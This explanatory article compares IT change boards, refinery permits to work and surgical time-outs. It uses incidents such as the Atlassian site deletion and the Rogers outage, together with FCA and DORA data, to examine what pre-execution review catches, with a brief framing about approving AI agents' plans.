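# Approving work before it starts: IT change boards, permits to work, surgical time-outs, and what they suggest for AI agents' plans

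## What can a review catch before work starts?

Pre-execution review is a check of proposed work, before it begins, by someone with the power to stop it. Three fields have made it a formal procedure. IT departments assess changes to live computer systems, often through a change advisory board (CAB), a group that either advises on whether to approve a change or makes the decision itself. Process plants such as refineries issue a permit to work, a signed, time-limited document that allows a specific job at a specific place under stated precautions. Surgical teams hold a time-out, a pause before the first incision to confirm the patient, procedure and site aloud.

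The same arrangement is possible for an AI agent, a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal from a person and pursues it by acting on other systems. It runs commands, edits files or sends messages, and chooses each step based on the last. Approving its plan means that a person reads the proposed steps and allows, changes or refuses them before the agent starts.

### Three jobs that went ahead

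On 5 April 2022 engineers at Atlassian, which sells the project-tracking software Jira, set out to delete an outdated app from their customers' sites. One team requested the deletion and supplied a list of identifiers, and another team ran the script. Atlassian (2022) explained in its incident review that the list identified whole customer sites, including all their products and data, instead of only the app. Colleagues who reviewed the script checked which interface it called and how, but not what the identifiers stood for. A test in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system, could not expose the mistake because the identifiers did not exist there. A first live run over 30 sites went well because the engineers had gathered those identifiers before the misunderstanding arose. The next run deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes and cut off 775 customers, some for up to 14 days.

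On 8 April 2004, two mechanics at the Ciniza oil refinery in New Mexico went to repair the seal of a spare pump for alkylate, a highly flammable ingredient of gasoline. The plant operator wrote a work permit and then had to isolate the pump, which means cutting it off from energy or dangerous substances and securing it in that state. He turned the wrench on the suction valve until it stood across the pipe, assumed the valve was closed, and attached his locks and tags. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Oil Refinery Fire and Explosion* (2005) explains that the valve was actually open, because the wrench sat on a removable square collar that somebody had fitted the wrong way round. A small indicator on the valve stem showed the true position. One of the mechanics noticed it but went to fetch materials without telling anyone. When the men unbolted the pump, alkylate burst out at about 350 degrees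 Fahrenheit and caught fire. Six employees were injured, and the damage came to more than $13 million.

In early 2011 a patient came to Fresno Surgical Hospital in California for an arthroscopy, a keyhole operation, on his left knee. State inspectors reconstructed the events in the California Department of Public Health's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2011). The anesthesiologist wrote "right" on the pre-anesthetic form. A physician assistant put the tourniquet on the right thigh, a nurse disinfected the right leg, and a technician draped it. At 2:05 p.m. the team held its time-out with everyone present, and the operating record gave the right knee as the correct site. Nobody had looked for the mark that should have shown where to cut. The surgeon operated on the wrong knee and finished at 2:25. A few minutes later he came back into the room and asked which knee he had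 operated on.

### Who asks, who allows, who does the work

Three roles recur in these reviews. The requester is the person who wants the work done, the approver is the person who allows it, and the executor is the person or system that does it.

| Case | Requester | Approver | Executor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted customer sites | Team that wanted the old app removed | Colleagues who reviewed the script | Team that ran the script |
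| Refinery pump | Maintenance supervisor who assigned the repair | Plant operator who wrote the permit | Two mechanics |
| Knee operation | Surgeon, with the patient's signed consent | Operating team, at the time-out | Surgeon, with the team's help |

The roles overlap more than the table suggests. At the refinery, the operator who wrote the permit had also turned the valve, so he was vouching for his own work. The surgeon asks for the operation, performs it, and is one of the people who confirm it. The IET, a British engineering institution, warns against the extreme form of this overlap, issuing a permit to oneself. Its *Permit to work systems* calls this "inherently less safe (even dangerous)" and adds that the practice is widespread.

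The manual for the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, WHO (2009), puts one person in charge of the checks, often the circulating nurse, and says that this coordinator "can and should" keep the team from moving on until each step is settled. It also acknowledges that this may irritate colleagues. With an AI agent, the person who set the goal is often both requester and approver, while the agent writes the plan and executes it.

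### Five kinds of fault

A plan is faulty here if carrying it out as proposed, under the actual conditions, would do harm or fail to achieve its aim. This excludes slips made during the work, which no earlier check can catch. The faults that remain fall into five kinds, and an approver needs different information to notice each.

Some plans aim the right work at the wrong target, as with the deleted sites and the knee. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, a state bulletin on medical errors, counted 25 wrong-site knee procedures, 92% of them on the wrong knee. To notice a wrong target, the approver has to see the actual target, identified directly, next to an independent statement of what the requester meant. Atlassian's reviewers would have needed a list showing each identifier's type, "site" or "app". The deletion interface accepted either type and gave no warning about which one it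 had received. Having an independent statement matters as much as seeing the target. In Fresno, the consent form the patient signed at 12:20 gave the left knee, while the anesthesiologist's form of 1:44 gave the right. Anyone who compared the draped leg with the later form would have found that they matched.

A plan can also have the right target and the wrong method. Atlassian's script could either mark data for deletion, which leaves it recoverable, or delete it permanently, as the law sometimes requires. According to the company statement quoted in TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* (2022), the engineers used the wrong mode as well as the wrong list. An approver can notice this only if the written request specifies the settings, including the mode, and the approver knows the work well enough to recognise that a gentler method exists. A summary such as "remove legacy app"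 would not show which mode the engineers planned to use.

The refinery's plan to unbolt the pump was sound only if the pump was isolated and empty, and it was not. *Permit to Work Systems*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, lists failure to isolate plant or drain lines among the ways in which permits lead to major hazards. In such a case the approver needs evidence of the equipment's present state, which the paperwork cannot supply. The locks and tags showed only that somebody believed the valve was closed. The valve's own indicator would have been better evidence, and a drain at the pump's low point better still. The operator did one test. He disconnected the vent hose, saw alkylate run out for a few seconds and then stop, and concluded that the pump had lost its pressure, but the vent line was blocked. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery had no procedure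 for verifying that a pump was isolated, depressurized and drained.

A review can also catch a clash between two jobs that are each sound but do harm together, provided the approver can see what other work is going on, where and when. For example, one crew may have a proper permit to weld while another has a proper permit to open a fuel line a few metres away. Checking either plan alone would not reveal the danger. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* therefore advises plants to display current permits together in a systematic arrangement and to link related ones, and HSE's *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* lists both display and "permit interaction" among the essentials of a system. An overview of other work is harder to get in IT. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, studied more than a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019 and found that most firms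 did not effectively track the changes made by their outside suppliers.

The fifth fault is that there is no way back. Unlike the others, it does nothing until something else goes wrong, and then it determines how bad the outcome is. Atlassian could restore a single deleted site, but it had no prepared method for restoring hundreds at once, and its first approach took about 70 steps. An approver who asked whether the deletion could be undone might well have been told yes. The useful evidence is a recovery tested at the scale of the planned work, and participants in the FCA's workshops likewise stressed well-tested rollback plans. Atlassian went further and decided to forbid any deletion of customer data that had not first passed through a recoverable stage. An incision cannot be undone, so surgical teams instead check that they have the means to rescue the patient. If the patient may lose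 more than half a litre of blood, the WHO manual strongly recommends placing at least two large intravenous lines, or a central one, before the first cut, and instructs the team to confirm that fluids or blood are available.

One plan can contain several of these faults. Atlassian's plan had the wrong target, the wrong method and no adequate way to undo the change, and its reviewers looked mainly at the method.

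### Four measures that are easy to confuse

Suppose an approver receives 100 plans, 5 of which are faulty. The approver stops 3 of the faulty plans and, by mistake, 2 sound ones. The other 95 go ahead.

The catch rate is the share of faulty plans that the review stops or corrects, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. The approval rate is the share of submitted plans that the approver lets through, here 95 out of 100, or 95%. The catch rate can't be worked out from the approval rate. An approver who stopped only the 5 faulty plans would have a 95% approval rate and a 100% catch rate, while one who stopped 5 sound plans instead would have the same approval rate and a catch rate of zero. If the approver had corrected the 3 faulty plans they caught and then approved them, the approval rate would have been 98% and the catch rate still 60%.

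The catch rate is also incomplete because it leaves out the 2 sound plans that the approver held up. An approver could score 100% by refusing every plan.

The other two measures concern the review itself. Recorded compliance is how often the paperwork says that the review was done. Fidelity is how far the reviewers carried it out as designed, as seen by an observer. Say that 98 of the 100 plans have a signed review form, and that an observer who sat in on every review saw all the required steps in 70 of them. Recorded compliance is then 98% and fidelity 70%. (An observer could instead score the share of steps completed in each review, which would usually give a higher number, so it matters which of the two a study reports.)

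The gap between these two is what went wrong in Fresno, where the time-out was recorded but the team did not look at the mark. The same gap appears in a December 2018 operation in California, which *Wrong Knee Again!* (2025), in the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions, describes from a state report. The surgeon had initialed the patient's right knee, but staff prepared the left leg before he came into the room. The operating record has a "yes" for the whole team's agreement on procedure, side and site, yet the surgeon and the nurse who signed it both said afterwards that they had not seen the mark during the time-out. The surgeon thought that antiseptic often wiped such marks off, but a nurse in the recovery area could still see his initials on the right knee.

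An organisation can get its approval rate and recorded compliance from its own files, but measuring fidelity requires an observer. The catch rate is the hardest to measure because it requires the total number of faulty plans, including those nobody noticed. In the FCA data, change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some firms' boards rejected none in 2019. Firms carried out nearly 68,000 major changes that year, and 2,600 incidents followed, a rate of 3.8%. So some faulty changes got through. But a rejected change never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have failed, and the number of faulty changes the boards caught is unknown. One way round this is the planted error, a mistake that a tester puts into a plan, under safe conditions, to measure whether reviewers notice it.

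### Benefits that leave no rejection behind

Defenders of review claim two further benefits for it, and neither depends on the approver refusing anything.

The first is that a requester who expects a review prepares better. *Permit to Work* (2020), which sets rules for the UK armed forces and defence ministry, requires the manager who owns the task to ensure that a risk assessment exists and that a competent person has drafted a safe method before anyone requests a permit. The officer who issues permits must be satisfied with both and may refuse. The manager therefore has a reason to find the open valve or the missing drain before filling in the form, and a fault removed at that stage never reaches the approver. If the prospect of review had led requesters to repair five more plans before submitting them, the figures in the example would still be 100 plans submitted, 5 faulty and 3 stopped,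 though the review would have prevented more faults through preparation than through refusal. This effect is plausible, and the rules show how it is meant to work, but they don't show how often managers respond this way.

The second benefit is that a review tells other people what is about to happen. HSE describes permits as effectively a means of communication between managers, supervisors, operators and those who do the work. In a WHO-style time-out, the surgeon tells the team about any critical or unusual steps, the expected length of the operation and the likely blood loss. The anesthesiologist may then have blood ready sooner. The operation still goes ahead as the surgeon proposed, so a tally of review decisions would count it simply as an approval.

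High approval rates can therefore mean more than one thing. The FCA thought its figures raised questions about the boards as a form of assurance, and suggested that many may act more as "flight control". Such a board could be useful if other teams reschedule their work, or put staff on standby, because of what they hear there. The list of approved changes wouldn't show whether they had, so one would have to ask those teams what they did differently.

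## How is a change to an IT system approved?

Many IT departments take their vocabulary for approving changes from ITIL, a body of guidance on running IT services published by PeopleCert. *Change enablement in ITIL®4*, a page by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives the official definition of a change, which is adding, modifying or removing anything that could directly or indirectly affect a service. This covers replacing a bank's payment software as well as adding one rule to a firewall, the filter that controls which computers may connect to which others.

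Suppose a retailer keeps its orders database on 20 identical machines, each with its own firewall. The finance team has a new reporting server that needs to read the orders, but the firewalls block it. An engineer on the reporting team, the requester, asks for a rule that lets the server connect.

### What the ticket contains

The request is a change ticket, which the FCA defines as a formal proposal to alter a product or system. Most organisations' forms have roughly the fields below. The last column uses the five kinds of fault described earlier: wrong target, wrong method, a system not in the state the plan assumes, a clash with other work, and no way back.

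| Field | Entry for the firewall change | Fault it can expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What changes | Allow 10.20.0.0/16 to reach the orders database on port 5432 | Wrong target |
| Why | The new reporting server, 10.20.4.17, must read order data | Wrong target, if someone compares it with the entry above |
| Affected systems | Firewalls on the 20 database machines; orders database | Wrong target, clash |
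| Risk and impact rating | Low risk, medium impact | None directly, but it decides how closely people look |
| Test evidence | Reporting server connected in the test copy | Wrong method |
| Implementation steps | Check the current rules, insert the new one above the rule that blocks everything else, test the connection | Wrong method, and unexpected state because the first step is a check |
| Rollback plan | Delete the rule and close any connections it allowed | No way back |
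| Time window | Thursday, 23:00 to 23:30 | Clash |
| Approvers | Head of networks, owner of the orders database | None directly, but it shows whether the right people have looked |

The address range in this ticket is wrong. The requester copied it from an older rule, and "10.20.0.0/16" covers 65,536 addresses, the retailer's whole office network. (An address has 32 binary digits; "/16" fixes the first 16 and leaves the other 16 free.) The rule would let any laptop in the office reach the database's login. The requester should have entered the single address in the "why" field. To catch the error, a reader has to compare the first two rows and know what "/16" means.

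Firewalls commonly read their rules from the top and apply the first one that fits, so a correct rule in the wrong place does nothing. Many also leave existing connections open after someone deletes the rule that allowed them, which is why the rollback plan has a second half. None of the usual fields directly covers the current state of the live system. Test evidence comes from a copy, which can differ from the live system, as Atlassian's did when it lacked the identifiers in the deletion script. Checking the live rules as the first implementation step partly fills that gap, but the result arrives after the approval.

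Departments also differ on when the requester has to supply all this. ITIL v5 Compass' *Change Enablement*, an unofficial summary, puts the planning of steps, timing and rollback after authorisation. ITU Online's *Change Management ITIL*, a training company's guide, makes rollback readiness part of the assessment before approval. Cisco's *Change Management*, a network manufacturer's guide, lists 14 steps for a normal change, with planning and testing first, technical sign-off seventh and authorisation tenth. The last two sequences seem safer to us, since an approver can hardly object to a missing rollback plan if it isn't due until after approval.

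### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Next, someone classifies the ticket. ITIL 4, the edition of 2019, has three types of change, which ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4* summarises.

A standard change is low-risk, repeatable and approved in advance. Metro State's *Change Management*, a university IT department's page, adds that a defined event must trigger the request and that the tasks must be well known, documented and proven. An approver reviews the procedure carefully once, and after that nobody assesses its individual uses. The retailer might treat admitting one more web server as a standard change if it already has dozens of the same kind.

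A normal change needs its own assessment and authorisation before it goes ahead, and the effort should grow with the risk. Some organisations divide normal changes into minor, significant and major. The reporting server's rule is a normal change because it opens a new path to order data.

An emergency change has to happen as soon as possible, for instance to end an outage or install a security patch. If attackers were flooding the retailer's database from a known address at two in the morning, a rule to block them would be an emergency change. A smaller group that can decide quickly approves it, and BMC, a software company, notes that scheduling and documentation have lower priority. A later review makes up for some of what people skipped. Deciding what counts as an emergency takes judgement. Emergencies made up 3% to 5% of changes in the FCA's sample, but almost 20% at some firms.

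A change's classification determines who approves it. ITIL calls the person or group that authorises a given kind of change the "change authority". According to BMC, this can be a team, a supervisor, the chief executive, a customer or a regulator, and ITSM.tools also lists peer review and automated checks. If the requester sets the risk rating that determines the authority, a requester who underestimates the risk also gets a lighter review.

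The idea of a change authority is fairly new, and so is the name of the practice around it. Earlier editions of ITIL called the practice change management. The first ITIL 4 book, published in February 2019, called it change control, but by October the publisher had renamed it change enablement. Anand (2019), who worked for the publisher, explained that readers thought the practice was about controlling teams, when its purpose was to control the rate of changes.

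The CAB lost its central place in the same edition. Under the previous edition, according to ITSM.tools, many people wrongly believed that every change had to go before the board. Karu (2023), a member of the team that revised the ITIL practices, complained that departments had often "sadly and wrongly" turned the advisory board into a Change Approval Board. The software vendor EasyVista says the board is now hard to find in ITIL 4's guidance.

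The current edition, ITIL (Version 5), keeps the name change enablement, according to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5)*, but its introductory book gives little detail. *ITIL Foundation (Version 5), what's new?* (Jouravlev and Griffith) refers readers to separate practice guides for the full guidance. PeopleCert planned to issue the new guides in the second half of 2026, according to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained*. The February 2026 exam syllabus, reprinted in *ITIL® 5 Foundation Courseware* (Bordewijk, 2026), does not test candidates on the three types of change, the change authority or the board. ITIL v5 Compass gives the same three types for the new edition, so the ITIL 4 definitions probably still hold, but only the official guide can confirm that.

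### The firewall change before the board

The retailer sends normal changes to a shared database to its CAB. The FCA's glossary describes such boards as supporting the assessment, prioritisation, authorisation and scheduling of changes. Participants in the FCA's workshops wanted firms to choose members carefully, so that the board checks each change from both a technical and a business perspective.

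At our retailer, the change manager, who runs the procedure and keeps the schedule, chairs the board's weekly meeting. The other members are network, server and database engineers, a security specialist, a sales manager, and someone from the help desk who will take the calls if orders stop. The change manager sends them the tickets a few days ahead. The board has an hour for 20 tickets, or three minutes each. The requester explains what the change is for, and members ask questions based on their own jobs, such as who will be on duty at 23:00. The board then approves the change, approves it with a condition, postpones it or refuses it. If the board only advises, the change authority decides afterwards.

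The members mostly see a summary: "Allow reporting server to read orders database", low risk, tested, rollback plan attached, Thursday at 23:00. The address range is in the full ticket, one click away. The network engineer or the security specialist could spot the error there, but the sales manager could not. If the department follows a sequence like Cisco's, an engineer has already approved the technical content by this stage, and the members have some reason to rely on that approval.

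The board is better placed to find clashes. It uses the change schedule, formerly called the change calendar, which lists planned changes with their times. As Open Exam Prep's *Change Enablement*, a study guide, explains, the schedule exists to reduce conflicts and let people know what to expect. In our example, the database team has its own ticket to move the orders database to 20 new machines on the same Thursday, between 22:00 and 02:00. The executor of the firewall change would therefore add the rule at 23:00 to machines that are about to go out of use, and the reporting server would still be locked out on Friday morning. A reviewer who read either ticket alone would not see this clash.

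The chair can see the overlap by sorting the schedule by time and affected system, but only because both tickets name the orders database. If the requester had written just "firewalls", someone at the table would have had to make the connection from memory. ITIL has a separate practice, service configuration management, for recording which components depend on which, and software that uses those records can flag such a clash even if the tickets use different names. The board moves the firewall change to Friday night and asks the requester to list the new machines instead.

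### The same change through a colleague and a pipeline

The other route has no meeting, but the retailer must keep its firewall rules as text in a shared file, much as programmers keep code. The requester edits the file and a colleague reviews the edit. A program called a pipeline then puts the new version through a fixed series of tests before installing it.

The colleague sees the old and new text side by side, with one added line: `allow tcp from 10.20.0.0/16 to orders-db port 5432`. Next to it is the requester's note about the reporting server at 10.20.4.17. The mistake is much easier to see here than it was for the board, because the exact target and the stated purpose are on the same screen, and the colleague works with such rules. The colleague still has to compare the two, though, and usually doesn't see what other teams are planning for Thursday.

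After the colleague approves, the pipeline loads the file into a test copy and confirms that the reporting server can connect. That test passes because the server's address falls within the range. The faulty rule would be stopped by a test that confirms an ordinary office laptop cannot connect, or by a fixed limit, such as rejecting any rule that admits more than 256 addresses, but only if someone had thought to add one of these checks beforehand.

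The pipeline then releases the change gradually, a method called canary deployment. The FCA's glossary describes it for software. The old and new versions run at the same time, and the new one gets perhaps 10% of the traffic at first and more as confidence grows. For a firewall rule, it makes sense to count machines instead of traffic. The pipeline installs the new file on 2 of the 20, waits half an hour and watches the numbers of failed connections and completed orders. If either number crosses a limit that the engineers set earlier, the pipeline automatically puts the old file back. A bad firewall rule can also cut the pipeline off from the machine, so the machine should restore its old rules after a few minutes unless it receives a confirmation.

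A gradual release is good at revealing a rule that blocks too much, because orders stop arriving on two machines while the other 18 keep receiving them. It is nearly useless for catching a rule that lets in too much. Admitting the 65,536 addresses disrupts nothing, so both figures stay normal and the pipeline installs the rule everywhere.

The clash with the database move could also go undetected, because the old machines are still running at 23:00 and every test succeeds. The pipeline would catch it only if its engineers had made it check the change schedule before installing anything. But if the new machines load their rules from the same shared file, they receive the new rule too and the clash never arises. This seems to us an underrated advantage of keeping the rules in one place.

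The approver is less obvious on this route. The colleague approves this particular edit, but the people who wrote the tests and set the limits have, in effect, approved in advance every change that passes them, as with a standard change.

Karu advises choosing a route according to who else the change affects. If a single team can analyse, schedule and deliver a change with little effect on others, it can skip, simplify or automate many of the formal steps. Changes that affect other teams need coordination. Our firewall rule involves reporting, networks and databases, so it might be sensible for the colleague and the pipeline to check the rule itself and for the change manager or the board to check the timing. Firms commonly mix approaches. In the FCA's sample, 84% of firms used DevOps, in which the people who write software and the people who run it work more closely together, often with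 pipelines like this one, but only 13% used it for all their software delivery.

### Carrying out the change and closing the ticket

When a change goes through the board, the executor opens the ticket on Friday night, checks the current rules on the new machines, adds the new one and tests the connection. If a step fails and can't be fixed in the time left in the window, the executor follows the rollback plan. The change manager compares what happened with what the ticket proposed, and someone reviews the outcome before closing the record. ITU Online's *Practical Approaches to Implement Change Management Processes in Your Organization Using ITIL* lists what that record should include: what changed, who approved it, when it went live, what testing took place and whether rollback was available. A pipeline can record most of this automatically.

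For an emergency change, this review may be the first time anyone outside the small group that decided on it reads the ticket. For the firewall change, it is another chance to compare the address range with the stated purpose, provided the reviewer asks more than whether the work succeeded. The reporting server connects, no orders failed and nobody has called the help desk, so a reviewer who looks only at those results would close the ticket as successful while the firewall still admits the whole office network.

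## Do change boards prevent failed changes?

The evidence doesn't settle whether change boards prevent failed changes. A clean test would send some changes to a change advisory board, keep similar changes away from it, and compare how often each group failed. The two largest bodies of evidence don't come from such a test. The FCA counted changes and incidents at financial firms but had no comparison group. DORA, a long-running survey programme on software delivery that now belongs to Google, compared organisations with and without outside approval, but relied on respondents' reports about their own workplaces. Together they make it doubtful that a board that must review every change prevents many failures, but they are much weaker evidence about a board that reviews only a few risky changes.

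### What the FCA counted

For its 2021 review, the FCA asked 23 firms (eight in wholesale finance, eight in retail and seven in insurance) for 18 measures of their technology changes in 2019, including the number of changes of each type and the number of incidents that followed. It also sent questionnaires on working practices, held workshops, and obtained complete change and incident logs from four more firms. A change was a root cause of 24% of the incidents that the firms rated as high severity that year.

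| Type of change | Changes in 2019 | Share that led to an incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% (2,600 incidents) |
| Emergency | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

For the first row, the FCA reports 13,767 incidents in its main text but nearly 20,000 in its annex on methods. The lower figure fits the 1.6% rate if the firms made about 860,000 changes, while the higher one would give a rate of about 2% on a million changes. The four extra firms may account for the difference, but the FCA doesn't explain it. Based on the lower total, major changes were about 8% of all changes and caused 19% of the incidents.

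We can't tell from the FCA's table whether boards prevent failed changes. Major changes get the most review and fail more than twice as often as the rest, but the FCA defines them as changes that a firm deems high risk or high impact, and adds that they usually need approval from management and a CAB. The risk that sends a change to the board also makes it more likely to fail. Major changes fail 3.8% of the time, so if they would fail 6% of the time without a board, the boards prevent more than a third of the failures. If the rate without boards would also be 3.8%, the boards prevent none, and if it would be 3%, the boards make things worse.

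The emergency figure could be misread in a similar way. Emergency changes get a quicker and lighter review, yet they led to incidents slightly less often than changes in general. The FCA suggests that an incident is often already open when engineers make an emergency change, so a failed fix may not appear as a new incident. It also says people may take more care in an emergency. Many emergency changes are probably also small, such as a single security patch, and that alone could lower the rate.

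The FCA also scored each firm on how many incidents its changes caused, how severe they were, how long they lasted and whether customers noticed, then looked for traits that the better firms shared. Firms had proportionally fewer incidents if their governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year, if they released smaller changes more often, or if they drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge to judge the impact of a change. A good board is supposed to provide something close to that range of knowledge. But "governance arrangements" covers much more than boards, 23 firms is a small sample, and firms with newer arrangements may have rewritten their rules because their changes kept failing.

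A firm with a large archive of tickets could do better than this. Suppose it sends every change with a risk score above 60 to the board. Changes that scored 59 and 61 should be nearly alike except for the review, so a difference in their failure rates would be fair evidence of the board's effect. This only works if requesters don't lower their scores to avoid review.

### What a 90% approval rate leaves open

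*When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, a Team Topologies article co-written by the founder of a company that sells change-tracking software, treats the boards' approval of over 90% of major changes as a finding that the boards were largely ineffective. The FCA drew a more cautious conclusion, which the arithmetic supports.

If the approval rate was exactly 90% and the 68,000 major changes that went live were the approved ones, the firms submitted about 75,556 changes and the boards refused about 7,556. If each of the 2,600 incidents counts as one faulty change that got through, the catch rate is the number of refused changes that would have failed, divided by that number plus 2,600. Nobody knows how many of the refused changes would have failed, so the table gives the catch rate for several possibilities.

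| Share of refused changes that would have failed | Faulty changes stopped | Sound changes stopped | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 7,556 | 0 | 74% |
| Half | 3,778 | 3,778 | 59% |
| One in five | 1,511 | 6,045 | 37% |
| 3.8%, as if the boards refused at random | 289 | 7,267 | 10% |
| None | 0 | 7,556 | 0% |

A board that refuses 10% of changes at random will catch about 10% of the faulty ones. The 74% in the top row holds only if boards refused only changes that were going to fail, never one that was merely badly timed or poorly documented. In that case, about 13% of all the major changes that firms submitted would have been faulty, over three times the failure rate among those that went ahead. The true figure is probably well below 74%, but the data don't show how far below.

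Because the FCA wrote "over 90%", the boards may have refused fewer than 10% of changes. At an approval rate of 95%, the catch rate would be 58% if every refused change would have failed, and 5% if the boards refused changes at random. At 99%, those figures would be 21% and 1%.

The calculation also depends on some assumptions that may be wrong:

- Every major change went to a board. The FCA's definition says "usually", and if some changes bypassed the board, it refused fewer than 7,556.
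- Each failed change caused exactly one incident. If some caused several, fewer than 2,600 faulty changes got through and the catch rate is higher.
- Every failure showed up as an incident. The firewall rule that admitted a whole office network would never have done so, and faults of that kind lower the true catch rate.
- A refusal was final. If a board sent a change back in March and approved a better version in April, the same change counts once as a refusal and once as a success.

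The largest gap in the argument against boards is that they can correct a plan and then approve it. If they refused plans at random but also repaired 2,000 faulty ones before approving them, their catch rate would be nearly half, with the same number of refusals and incidents. The argument is strongest at the firms where nothing was refused all year. Refusal caught no faults there, so any benefit must have come from corrections, better preparation or scheduling. A firm that wants to defend its board should be able to give examples of these.

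### What the DORA surveys found

DORA uses a few measures of software delivery. Lead time is how long finished code takes to reach users, deployment frequency is how often a team releases, and time to restore is how long it takes to recover from an incident. The change fail rate is the share of releases that damage the service and need a fix.

The best-known claim against boards comes from *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim. It draws on surveys from 2014 to 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. In the passage that Team Topologies reproduces, they found that approval by someone outside the team correlated with worse lead time, deployment frequency and restore time, but not with the change fail rate. They concluded that outside approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all".

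DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) examined the question with almost 1,000 new respondents, comparing two kinds of change process. The formal kind required an external body such as a CAB, or a senior manager, to approve significant changes. The other was light and clearly understood, so that team members knew every step from "submitted" to "accepted". Respondents whose organisations had the formal process were 2.6 times more likely to be "low performers", the weakest of four groups that DORA formed from the measures above. Those with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was linked to lower fail rates.

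Only 12% of the sample were low performers, so most organisations with formal outside approval were not in that group. If half of the respondents had such approval, and if 2.6 is a ratio of probabilities, then about 17% of those with it were low performers, compared with about 7% of the others.

DORA also suggested how boards might do harm. Approval takes time, so teams save up their edits and release them in larger, riskier batches. Say a team makes 20 small edits a month, each with a 2% chance of causing a failure. If it releases them one at a time, about 2% of its releases fail. If it waits for a monthly board and releases all 20 together, the release has about a 33% chance of failing. The number of faulty edits is the same in both cases, so part of the rise in the failure rate comes only from counting releases instead of edits. The main harm comes after a failure, when engineers have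 to search 20 edits for the cause instead of one.

DORA reports that its data supported this hypothesis, which seems slightly at odds with its other result. If approval leads to larger batches and larger batches lead to more failures, organisations with formal approval ought to report more failures, unless the review catches some faults and the two effects roughly cancel. DORA's published analysis doesn't separate these possibilities.

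### How far to trust the surveys

The fail-rate question is the weakest part for our purposes. Respondents chose among six bands, and the typical respondent in each of the top three groups chose the lowest, 0% to 15%. The FCA's averages, 1.6% for all changes and 3.8% for major ones, would also fall in that band. DORA's question therefore could not detect a valuable improvement such as a board cutting failures from 4% to 2%.

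The "low performer" label has a related problem, because three of the four measures behind it concern speed. A team that waits for a weekly meeting has a longer lead time almost by definition, so some of the link between boards and low performance comes from how performance is measured. Harvey (2026) writes in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* that in the first survey, in 2014, the change fail rate did not correlate well enough with the other measures to form a single scale with them. DORA now separates throughput from instability and counts recovery time as throughput. A result based on these separate categories would be easier to interpret than the 2019 one.

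Poor performance could also lead to more approvals, rather than the reverse. DORA warns that organisations often respond to problems with releases by adding approvals. This could explain the finding, because organisations with troubled software would then be the ones that acquire boards. Size could also distort the finding. Respondents from organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and DORA blames this partly on their heavyweight processes, though large organisations differ from small ones in many other respects. The 2019 data were collected at a single point in time and the statistical method is based on correlations, so neither can show whether the approvals or the poor performance came first.

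DORA recruited respondents through its own and its sponsors' contacts and asked them to pass the survey on. It acknowledges that this probably limits the sample to organisations that already know DevOps. People who have adopted DevOps may well think poorly of change boards, and they were rating their own organisations. Toby Weston, who helped run DORA's survey at Deutsche Bank, also worries in the Team Topologies article that experienced teams may judge themselves more harshly than inexperienced ones, which would blur real differences.

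The 2019 report also says, inconsistently, that earlier research had found heavyweight approval to be "negatively correlated with change failure rates". Read literally, that would mean fewer failures where approval was heavier, a point in favor of boards. It is probably a slip, because the next paragraph says that the absence of a link is consistent with earlier research and cites the same 2014 survey. But people who quote DORA as conclusive on this point should know about it.

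*The New Change Management*, from the research firm Forrester, reports a similar result to DORA's from a separate survey. Sending all changes to a CAB had no correlation with better availability, better business results or a lower change failure rate, while effective change management as a whole correlated strongly with availability. This is evidence against sending every change to the board regardless of risk, but it doesn't show what happens when a board sees only the dangerous changes.

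Despite these objections, the evidence is still useful. Outside approval slows delivery, for a reason obvious enough that the claim doesn't depend on surveys. If boards prevented failures on a large scale, for example by cutting the failure rate from 40% to 10%, repeated surveys should have detected it, and they haven't. They could easily have missed a modest benefit.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* currently recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with automated tests as support. It says boards are good at telling people about changes but often too far from the work to understand the consequences. It would keep them for coordinating between teams and for business decisions such as trading speed against risk, a role that resembles the "flight control" the FCA described. The advice seems reasonable, but the FCA's data only partly support it. Firms that released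 more often had fewer incidents, yet firms that described more of their development as DevOps had a slightly higher failure rate, in a sample too small for a firm conclusion. The FCA also listed peer review and manual testing among the methods prone to human error.

### Three network outages

Three large telecoms failures show in more detail how a faulty change gets past the people who might have stopped it. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody investigates the faulty changes that the same companies caught. The published accounts focus on the checks around a change board, such as risk ratings, peer review and impact meetings, rather than on a board's decision.

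On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million customers of the Canadian telecoms company Rogers lost their mobile, internet and phone service for about a day, and many could not reach 911. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for Canada's telecoms regulator, traces the failure to a tidying-up job in which staff deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which pass routing information to the core of the network. Without the filter, these routers sent the core far more routes than it could process. The core routers had no limit on how many routes they would accept, and they crashed within minutes.

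The deletion happened in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had rated the first change as high risk and later ones as medium. By the sixth phase the rating had dropped to low, because the company's algorithm took earlier successes into account. At that rating, staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval at a higher level. Xona Partners considers the low rating contrary to industry practice, which is to treat changes to routing filters as high risk even when earlier work has gone well.

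The algorithm was flawed because the phases were different jobs. Success in phase five is evidence about phase six only to the extent that both could fail in the same way. Atlassian made a similar inference after its first 30 deletions went well, though the next run used a different kind of identifier. Even when the jobs are identical, a few successes are weak evidence, since a job that fails 45% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

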